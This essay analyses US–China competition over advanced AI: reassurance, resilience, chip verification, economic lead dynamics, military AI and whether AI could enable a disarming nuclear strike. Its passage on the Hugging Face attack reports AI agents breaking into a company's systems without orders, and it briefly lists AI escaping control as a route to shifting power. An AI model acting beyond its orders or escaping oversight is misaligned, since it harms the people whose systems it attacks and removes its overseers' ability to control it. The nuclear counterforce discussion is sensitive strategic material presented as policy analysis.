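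Suppose Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true. They would see a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster. If American reassurance reduced the last of these chances from 50 to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 5 per cent. That might be enough to stop them from risking a nuclear war, even if they still didn't trust the United States. The reassurance wouldn't have to last forever, because China might eventually catch up.

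This is a good argument for taking modest measures seriously. However, a government could still consider a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed intolerable, and nobody knows how much risk Chinese leaders would accept.

Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence, which goes further than promising restraint in its use. They assume states know that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, which is close to the situation where, by this argument, promises of restraint are least believable. If they are right about the advantage, an agreement not to build superintelligence would be more reassuring than a promise not to misuse it. If the advantage is doubtful, a promise may be enough, and states have less reason to give up the technology.

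### Resilience without trust

Mazarr doubts that any state will gain a sudden and complete advantage. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive sooner in some fields than in others. Even then, scientists would have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the resulting products. He worries less about one state suddenly overpowering the rest than about a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to create pathogens or attack infrastructure.

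His proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of what they would do under MAIM. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it did not appear to want to subjugate other countries. It would improve its intelligence about foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

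Mazarr's strategy centres on resilience. He wants much better cybersecurity, stronger protection for critical infrastructure, and plans for keeping the country running when important systems fail. He also wants the United States to retain many ways of retaliating, so that no rival could expect to go unpunished for an attack that used superintelligence. He sees this kind of resilience as the counterpart of second-strike capability, which kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war.

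Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War for their AGI Rideout strategy. They want a more resilient AI industry and new ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons of America's adversaries. Their aim is for the United States to avoid a strategic disaster however the AI race develops, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) similarly treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

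Resilience has practical advantages over promises. A country can strengthen its power grid without persuading its rivals of its good intentions, and the grid will still be stronger after an election, whereas a new government might abandon a promise. Many such measures would also help against criminals, terrorists and natural disasters, so the money might be well spent even if superintelligence never arrived.

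The effectiveness of resilience is less certain if superintelligence would produce one new weapon after another, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Better cybersecurity would help prevent subnuclear dominance, but it wouldn't protect missile submarines from a new way of finding them. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress. The Rideout strategy is meant to suit any course the race takes, but it too depends on having enough time to develop countermeasures.

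Resilience can also frighten rivals. A country that can survive retaliation may feel freer to attack, which is why missile defence has often caused alarm. Backup generators for hospitals are unlikely to worry rivals, but systems that counter their most advanced weapons might, particularly if they could also stop nuclear missiles.

Resilience and reassurance can also conflict. If the United States hid parts of its AI industry, as Mazarr recommends, China would find it harder to check how those parts were being used and would have more reason to doubt American promises. The two governments might reduce this problem by agreeing on what each may inspect.

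### What rivals could check by agreement

Satellites and spies can find large data centres, but they reveal little about the work inside. Inspectors with permission to enter could learn much more, but they might also learn secrets the state needs to protect. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security.

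Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and when it is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. AI in general is a poor candidate for an agreement by this standard. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be a better candidate, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its results. They may be too optimistic, since a data centre can easily switch from serving customers to AI research. They accept that verification would become harder if developers could train a model across many sites or with far less computing power.

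The simplest approach would be to account for chips. Each country would declare how many advanced chips it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare the declarations with factory and sales records. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. But sampling declared chips wouldn't reveal any that the government had never declared. To find those, inspectors would need reliable records from the factories and their suppliers.

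A rival can know where a country's chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to make hardware enforce agreed limits on the AI that runs on it. In principle, a chip could block its own use in a forbidden training run and prove compliance without revealing the details of the model. That would ease the conflict between transparency and security. Patell and Guest report that James Petrie and Onni Aarne, two of the main researchers behind the idea, think flexHEGs could preserve a balance of power when one country would otherwise pull far ahead.

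This technology is not ready, and Petrie and his colleagues estimated in 2025 that it might take several years to develop. It would have to resist tampering by governments that owned the chips and could take them apart in their own laboratories. Both sides would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and to deal with the many older chips that lacked the technology. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to define, but better algorithms would let developers do more within it each year. A rule against developing dangerous capabilities would be much harder to turn into something a chip could measure.

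The level of verification needed depends on the game. Suppose inspections made each government 60 per cent confident that the other was holding back. In the earlier illustration, this would be enough to sustain cooperation if both feared losing control of AI, but not if the only danger was a war provoked by a lone racer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would want to race even if it were certain that the other was holding back, so inspections would help only if they allowed each side to punish cheating. Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of an arms race would make other forms of enforcement unnecessary, which is reasonable if they are right that the game is a trust dilemma.

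### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). On 25 September, after another summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

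The Chinese government's statement of 26 September calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American government said both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government said only that it valued the American use of the term. The difference may not matter much, since the American government now uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI. But it leaves unclear whether the two governments mean to discuss the prospect of one country dominating the other or more ordinary problems with AI.

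A channel for discussing incidents could help in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could explain what happened before Beijing treated it as the start of an attack. This would reduce the pressure to strike first, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared being much weaker in five years. For that, the two countries would probably need something closer to Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack each other's AI projects, or chip declarations that inspectors could verify. Talks alone don't limit what either country may build, so a government that was only stalling would have good reason to take part in them.

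## Whether a lead in AI becomes economic and military power

A country benefits from a better AI model only by using it, and its lead can disappear at any stage between the laboratory and the factory or battlefield. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country that had it would still need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS says this may sometimes be unworkable.

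CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance of power. AGI could speed up economic growth, give a state more influence over the information the world sees, provide new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or have indirect political effects. Aschenbrenner's case for dominance relies mainly on growth and military capabilities. This report assumes reliable control, which rules out escape.

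The leader can influence information abroad only if foreigners keep using its systems. A government that suspected an American chatbot of shaping its voters' opinions could switch to another supplier, such as one of the Chinese firms that let anyone download their models. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, describes how the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing. He doubts that they can if the best models still need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. They might then have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

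Political effects could undo much of what a country gains from AI. CNAS wants governments to cushion AGI's effects on society so that people don't turn against each other. Jackson argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social upheaval. A country that adopted AI later but limited that harm could overtake the first adopter. For example, suppose AI brings either country benefits of 100 a year. The first adopter loses 40 a year to such harm, while a rival that starts three years later loses only 20. The rival's total net benefit catches up 12 years after the first country adopts AI.

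This works because the example's benefits add up rather than compound. If each year's gains made the next year's growth faster, the first adopter could be too far ahead to catch by then. Reliable control would also remove some of the harms Jackson has in mind, though not misuse or mass unemployment.

### How the length of a lead affects growth

Suppose the leader's economy is 1.5 times the size of its rival's, and AI raises the leader's growth to 30 per cent a year while the rival grows at 4 per cent. The ratio between the two economies increases by a quarter each year (1.30 / 1.04 = 1.25) and reaches 10 to 1 after about eight and a half years. But if the rival adopts the same technology after one year and matches the leader's growth, the ratio stops rising at about 1.9 to 1.

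Growth of 30 per cent is within the range Aschenbrenner considers plausible. The effect is much smaller in a RAND growth model. In its simulations of 2025 to 2045, adopting AI agents that can copy themselves could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the leader grew at 7.8 per cent a year and the rival at 4, the leader's economy would take about 53 years to become ten times the size of the rival's.

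| Years before the rival matches the leader's growth | Final ratio if the leader grows 30 per cent a year | Final ratio if the leader grows 7.8 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 13.97 | 2.15 |

The length of the lead therefore matters as much as the speed of growth, because one year of extremely fast growth changes the ratio less than ten years of fast growth.

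These calculations keep growth rates constant until the rival catches up. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if growth kept speeding up. With AGI and robots, a country could use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output, so a bigger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is an economy's initial size, t is time and k sets the pace. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size.

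If the two economies start at 1.5 and 1 and k is 0.04, they initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The ratio reaches 10 to 1 after almost 16 years, even though neither country ever has better technology. Less than a year later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe growth for a limited period. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

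When economic growth is accelerating, a fixed delay also leaves a country further behind, just as it does with AI capability. In the central scenario of an economic model from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Forethought argues that if a country producing less than half of world output tried to outgrow the rest of the world, the others could form a trading bloc and outpace it, because countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought thinks that share could reach about 70 per cent with a rise comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce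 more than half.

If the leader stopped trading, it would also have to replace its imports, and no country can make advanced chips by itself. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader might accept that loss if it expected its output to double every year afterwards.

Forethought finds diffusion a more convincing objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while other countries can copy it. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Foreign companies can train their own models on the answers of an AI they pay to use, and they can take apart robots they have bought to see how they work. AI labour is also most valuable in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States.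 In Forethought's example, American AI would tell German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories, and the robots would remain in Germany.

It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends current controls on chip exports. American policy in 2026 partly conflicts with this approach. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from the rest, but its plan for achieving dominance relies on technology exports. If Forethought is right, those exports would help other countries keep up.

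A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong replied that an intelligence explosion would make secrets much easier to keep, because if AI did all the research, no human employee would know anything worth stealing. The reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a strong trade embargo. The argument about secrecy may be right for research, but it is less convincing for products, because a customer who owns a robot can take it apart even if the country that made it hides how it was designed.

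### When a lead grows by itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, models the forces that make a lead in AI grow or fade. It tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But copying and saturated markets shrink the gaps.

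In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the leader pulls away if β × ρ is greater than d × e. β is how strongly wider use improves AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases use, and d and e are the annual rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise shrink. If d and e are both 0.2, d × e is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because β × ρ is 0.01, but keeps growing if they are both 0.3, because β × ρ is 0.09.

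This condition is unnecessary if there is an intelligence explosion, because the gap in quality then widens by itself. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times under different assumptions, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About a fifth of the runs were stable, meaning the gap faded. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. Of the runs that ended this way, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion.

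These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew his assumptions at random. In five-eighths of the range for technology, the leader's advantage feeds on itself, so most runs assumed an intelligence explosion. To set the top of that range, he assumed that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would remain after rivals copied it. He chose that figure for simplicity, and nobody has measured it. In the runs where the gap grew without becoming extreme, the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

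A longer head start made extreme results more common. When investment responded quickly, their share rose from 46 per cent with a three-month lead to 62 per cent with a two-year lead. But the share of stable runs hardly changed. In this model, the strength of the feedbacks determines whether the gap grows, and the head start mostly affects how large it gets. In the earlier example of growth at 30 per cent, the rival could stop the gap from widening by adopting the leader's technology. But if the leader's AI improves itself, the rival may adopt last year's technology every year and still fall further behind.

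Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably, so his results apply to a world where AI is controllable. He leaves out misuse, and he keeps the feedbacks at the same strength for 20 years, even though a follower facing ruin would probably change its policies. When he lets the follower respond, it gains much more by acting while the gap is small. Intervention mostly has little effect on intelligence explosions once they are under way.

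### What analysts have measured so far

Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind in 2025, a short lag given that even a full year changes little in the growth example. Such estimates rest largely on how released models perform, and a company may do well on tests by training its model on a rival's answers, without being able to invent the next technique.

According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that developers use to train and run most AI.) He also reports that American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2024 and Chinese organisations produced 15, though China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers.

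A fivefold advantage in computing power might be expected to give the United States a lead of more than six months. Sytsma cites the researchers Eth and Davidson, who found that improvements in AI software had recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. At that rate, five times the computing power is equivalent to about 14 months of software progress. The actual lead may be shorter partly because American companies divide their chips among competing projects and millions of customers, and because Chinese companies copy methods quickly. A large advantage in resources has produced only a modest lead, which is some evidence for continuity. But a government might lengthen the lead by pooling its companies' chips.

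It is harder to tell whether AI is already speeding up AI research. A developer can measure how much of its code an AI writes or how many experiments it runs. But these figures describe activity within one company, which has an interest in the answer, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. If AI did three-quarters of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go four times as fast. If checking the AI's work then doubled the time people spent, the project would go only twice as fast.

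Independent analysts can estimate how quickly AI software improves overall, as Eth and Davidson did. They think automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times faster. Their six-month doubling time describes recent progress, whereas the speed-up is a forecast for when AI has fully taken over the research. Neither measures how much of the recent progress is due to AI. To measure that, analysts would have to check whether the doubling time shortens as companies hand more research to AI without also giving it more chips.

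Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies said they were using AI agents at least moderately. Only one in five of the companies surveyed had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte asked only companies that already used AI, so the share of all companies using agents at least moderately is presumably lower.

However, a survey about AI use can't show how much more a company produces because of it. CFR argues that the countries with the best models won't necessarily benefit most, because the gains also depend on labour markets, public finances and how ready a society is for change. That agrees with Ding's theory that wide use matters more than being first. The RAND estimate of 3.8 percentage points comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show that AI has raised growth anywhere.

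### Whether better AI wins battles

AI might affect military power sooner than it affects economic growth, by helping existing forces fight better. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides the question into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It concludes that the US military should use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyberattack, which might require American forces to change important parts of how they traditionally operate.

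ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* says the RAND analysts compare quantity and quality using Lanchester's square law, a simple model of attrition. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If each of 300 jets is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

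The drones might also be cheaper. The analysts estimate that a robotic fighter would cost about 1/4.7 as much as China's crewed J-20. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much in total as the jets.

Germany's first jet fighter had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and the RAND analysts think neither side can expect much more than that against a sophisticated opponent. Aschenbrenner expects AI to produce an advantage more like the one in the Gulf War, in which, by his figures, Iraq lost about 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost. If the jets were 100 times as lethal as the drones, the other side would need more than 3,000 drones, which would cost over twice as much as the jets.

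So the dominance view holds only if a lead in AI produces a gap in quality far above nine to one. The Gulf War is weak evidence that it would, because Iraq was not a sophisticated opponent. The square law assumes that every aircraft in a force can join the fight, which may not be true of cheap drones that have to fly a long way first.

If the side with more drones wins, the country with the better AI model may not have the better air force. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that to mass-produce autonomous drones, the United States would need far more manufacturing capacity and non-Chinese components that don't yet exist.

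Military writers disagree about whether AI will make hiding impossible. Opinio Juris (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the arms company Anduril, who predicted that as sensors improve "there will be nowhere to hide". It also describes how generative AI can deceive sensors by faking voices and messages. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI may help those who hide at least as much as those who seek them.

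The RAND analysts imagine a "fog of war machine" that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. ScienceBlog reports their argument that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve every such problem quickly. But an approximate answer may be good enough to aim a missile. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have, so a hider who keeps the sensors from seeing anything useful doesn't need to be smarter than the AI analysing the data.

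Low-tech deception already works against some AI systems. Steckler mentions US Marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data. An army can keep fighting after losing some of the tanks that a good sensor detects, so even fairly unreliable decoys are useful.

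The RAND analysts expect armed forces with advanced AI to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. An AI general could process more reports than any human headquarters, but a unit at the front would still know things that headquarters did not, especially if jamming cut off its communications. AI would make both levels more capable, so the state with the better AI would still gain an advantage, though perhaps not enough to make up for having much smaller forces.

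A short lead in AI could matter a great deal in cyber warfare, because a state can copy a cyberweapon at almost no cost. Attackers also have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness in systems that defenders must protect completely. The RAND analysts think AI could eventually reverse this advantage by writing software with fewer flaws. But power companies and armed forces run a lot of old software, and replacing it takes years. During that time, a state could exploit flaws that its AI found faster than its rivals could repair them. Defenders who rely on AI also give attackers something new to compromise.

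The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a war between states. An attacker that can break into a technology company's systems might not be able to disable a well-defended power grid, or keep it disabled while engineers try to repair it. The agents also attacked without orders, whereas a government planning a war would need its agents to hit the right target at the right time.

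### What AI has achieved in current wars

In the American war against Iran, American forces have used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps them find and select targets. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that AI image analysis had increased the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, increased it to 5,000.

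American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, the system could process almost 15 times as many targets as the forces hit. Something other than the speed of analysis probably limited the campaign by then, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

Steckler grants that these systems have greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but says that this has not led to strategic success. He notes that the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam was a notoriously poor measure of success. Claude also reportedly played a part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is unclear. Reports like these show that an armed force used AI, but not that the force won anything it would otherwise have lost.

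Ukraine provides better evidence of an advantage, at least on a small scale. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting one drone to its target takes an average of 1.3 drones instead of almost seven. The strikes are still not very precise, and every drone needs at least one human pilot.

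The advantage is also hard to keep. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for 300 dollars per drone. Both sides' drones have contained Nvidia processors designed to run AI on small machines, and Russia obtains these processors on the grey market. Many units have dealt with jamming without AI, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. Useful military AI can evidently reach both sides within a single war, which supports the continuity view. This is weaker evidence about the largest models, which need far more hardware than a drone can carry.

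Steckler identifies eight barriers to adoption in the US military: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial weakness, testing, integration and oversight. The Army, for example, took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Its data are often scattered and unlabelled, and the best object-recognition models that can run on drones perform roughly 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. He thinks a total war against a rival such as China would reduce most of these barriers, but by then it might be too late to redesign the armed forces and build factories. Software faces fewer obstacles, which may be why AI has spread faster in targeting than in autonomous weapons.

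### What would settle the question

The military evidence so far favours continuity. AI has made some tasks much faster or more reliable, but none of the cases from Iran or Ukraine shows anything close to the crushing superiority that the dominance view requires. But both wars involved today's AI, and the dominance view is mainly about systems that don't exist yet. The economic evidence is less decisive. America's share of computing power gives the dominance view some support, while the short American lead over China suggests that AI still spreads quickly.

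A widening gap between the best American and Chinese models would be the clearest early sign of dominance, particularly if it widened as companies handed more of their research to AI. Analysts would have to measure that gap in capability as well as in months, since a constant six-month lag becomes more serious as progress speeds up. They would also need to know what unreleased models can do. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast countries adopt AI, how intensively they invest in hardware and how much AI improves through use.

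If the gap did widen, the next step would be to check whether the leader's economic output also grew faster. If it grew ten percentage points faster than its rival's for a few years, that would be strong evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. High spending on data centres would be weaker evidence, because a country can build them without getting much from them.

For conventional forces, analysts could compare the losses of two opponents with similar weapons but different AI, either in realistic exercises or in a war. At a loss ratio of two or three to one, a determined rival could compensate with numbers. At 100 to 1, the rival would need ten times as many weapons and might have little to rely on except its nuclear forces.

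## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

To remove a rival's second-strike capability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons within minutes, delay any order to fire the rest, and shoot down whatever the rival still launched. Strategists call complete success a "splendid first strike". Fearon doubts that AI could make such a strike reliable. Pimpale, in his AI Frontiers article of June 2026, thinks a state with a large lead in AI could have a realistic chance of success by the mid-2030s.

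Missile silos are much easier to find than some other weapons because they can't move, so the attacker's problem is hitting them before their missiles launch. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing back when their sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. Pimpale thinks missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

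He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. Bombers are then at their airfields, mobile launchers in their garrisons and many submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. But the preparations would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces. If word of them leaked, the rival would send its launchers and submarines out to hide. It would probably do the same in any crisis serious enough to make its enemy consider such an attack.

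### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks most electromagnetic radiation, so radar can't directly detect a submerged submarine, and navies mostly listen for submarines instead. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping adds more noise every year. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that modern submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Active sonar, which sends out sound and picks up the echo, can find even a silent submarine, but only within perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres. It also reveals the searching ship's position.

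From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States tracked many Soviet submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had installed underwater microphones. Pimpale quotes a commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who said the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". But he also quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who doubted in 2018 that the United States could reliably find China's missile submarines in a crisis, even though they are noisier than Russia's.

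Other sensors also have limits. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance. A Chinese detector from 2017 could reportedly work at 6 kilometres. It would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to work at 60. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar can look for a submarine's wake on the surface, even at night or through cloud, but a slow, deep submarine leaves little wake. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, can detect submarines down to about 200 metres but doesn't work through cloud. Neither radar nor lidar works under sea ice.

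AI could combine faint signals from all these sensors, and it could steer underwater drones that follow a submarine for weeks. The drones would matter because a satellite sighting soon goes out of date. An hour after a satellite loses a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys submarines within about 3.6 kilometres, so the attacker would need at least eight to cover that area. After ten hours it would need more than 750.

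The submarine's owner can respond by sending it deeper, running it more slowly or hiding it under ice. Decoys can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A captain who suspects a drone is following can lead it past friendly sensors, a manoeuvre the Soviet navy called "delousing". Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. No foreign navy could follow them there, though satellites would have far less water to search.

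A country hiding its submarines can usually adapt more cheaply than a country searching for them, because decoys and new patrol routes cost less than an ocean-wide network of sensors. That might change if a new sensor made the submarines themselves obsolete. Pimpale estimates that new submarines would take at least five to seven years to build, even with very advanced AI, whereas an attacker with a large enough lead in AI could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years. The analyst Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy also cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale grants that Stefanick may be right, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

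### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. The trucks are easier to find than submarines, because satellites can see them whenever they are in the open. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, and Pimpale thinks a constellation that could track trucks continuously across a whole country is possible even without better AI. AI would make it possible to examine all the images. Developers could train it on pictures of the launchers, some of which China has paraded through Beijing.

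An attacker might not need to know a launcher's exact position. In most public studies, Winter-Levy says, the attacker finds the rough area and bombards all of it with nuclear warheads. If AI narrowed that area, the attacker would need fewer warheads and might be able to attack every launcher at once.

Many of the countermeasures are simple. Crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels and cover roads with netting. Pimpale accepts that a state could screen its patrol routes within months, using metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. Fake launchers also help. Suppose a state has 100 real launchers and 900 fakes, and the attacker's AI identifies 95 per cent of each correctly. The attacker would strike 95 real launchers and 45 fakes instead of all 1,000 vehicles, but five real launchers would survive.

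Hiding is cheaper than finding at first, but its costs could rise. As sensors improved, the rival might need sealed tunnels and electric engines that produce no exhaust. The result would resemble the network of shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned because of the expense. Pimpale regards this as a partial victory for the attacker, because the rival would have turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. The fixed force might still deter an attack if the attacker had to destroy every shelter without knowing which ones held missiles.

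### Disabling command and communications

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The United States controls its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. AI would be little help against those, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them.

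Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help. Much of the software is old and probably has flaws, which AI is already good at finding. Fearon proposes air-gapping these systems (keeping them off all outside networks) and protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. Air gaps aren't perfect, since Stuxnet crossed one to reach Iran's centrifuges. But an attacker that explores such a network may be discovered, and the defender can then repair the flaw. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because that might look like the start of a war, so it would have to practise on a copy built from what its spies had learned.

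A successful cyberattack might only gain the attacker some time. Fearon expects any damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has a system that would pass authority to military officers if an attack hit Moscow.

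Pimpale agrees that cutting communications probably wouldn't prevent retaliation by a state that had prepared for it. He thinks a short delay would still help the attacker destroy more silos, and guesses that killing the country's leaders would add about ten minutes to the delay, though it would also leave fewer people able to surrender. The defender can cheaply protect its communications with silos by burying many separate cables. Submarines can't use cables, so an attacker has a better chance of delaying orders to them.

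### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. While its engines are burning, it is easy to see and hasn't yet released warheads or decoys, but only a nearby interceptor can reach it. The heavy warheads then coast through space, where light decoys follow the same path. Air resistance separates them when they fall back into the atmosphere, but the defender then has only seconds to act, and each interceptor battery can protect only a small area.

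The United States has 44 interceptors designed to hit warheads in space. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If the interceptors' failures were independent, firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 per cent. But 11 warheads would use up all the interceptors, and there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one warhead got through.

AI might help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy points out that developers would need good data on enemy decoys to train such a system, and that rivals could hide this data or falsify it during missile tests. The retaliating state could also fire many missiles at once, or use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight.

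A state that no longer trusted its missiles might consider hiding nuclear weapons in its enemy's territory, though this would be extremely dangerous. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle in small nuclear devices in advance, since smugglers already bring in large quantities of drugs. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

### Whether AI could make missile defence affordable

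Pimpale argues that cost rather than physics has prevented disarming strikes. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor costs 10 million, the defender can't afford enough interceptors to match the attacker's missiles. If AI lowered the cost of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars and the missile still cost 1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

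He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. But his example requires a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even at equal prices, the defence would spend more than the attacker if it needed several interceptors for each warhead or wasted them on decoys.

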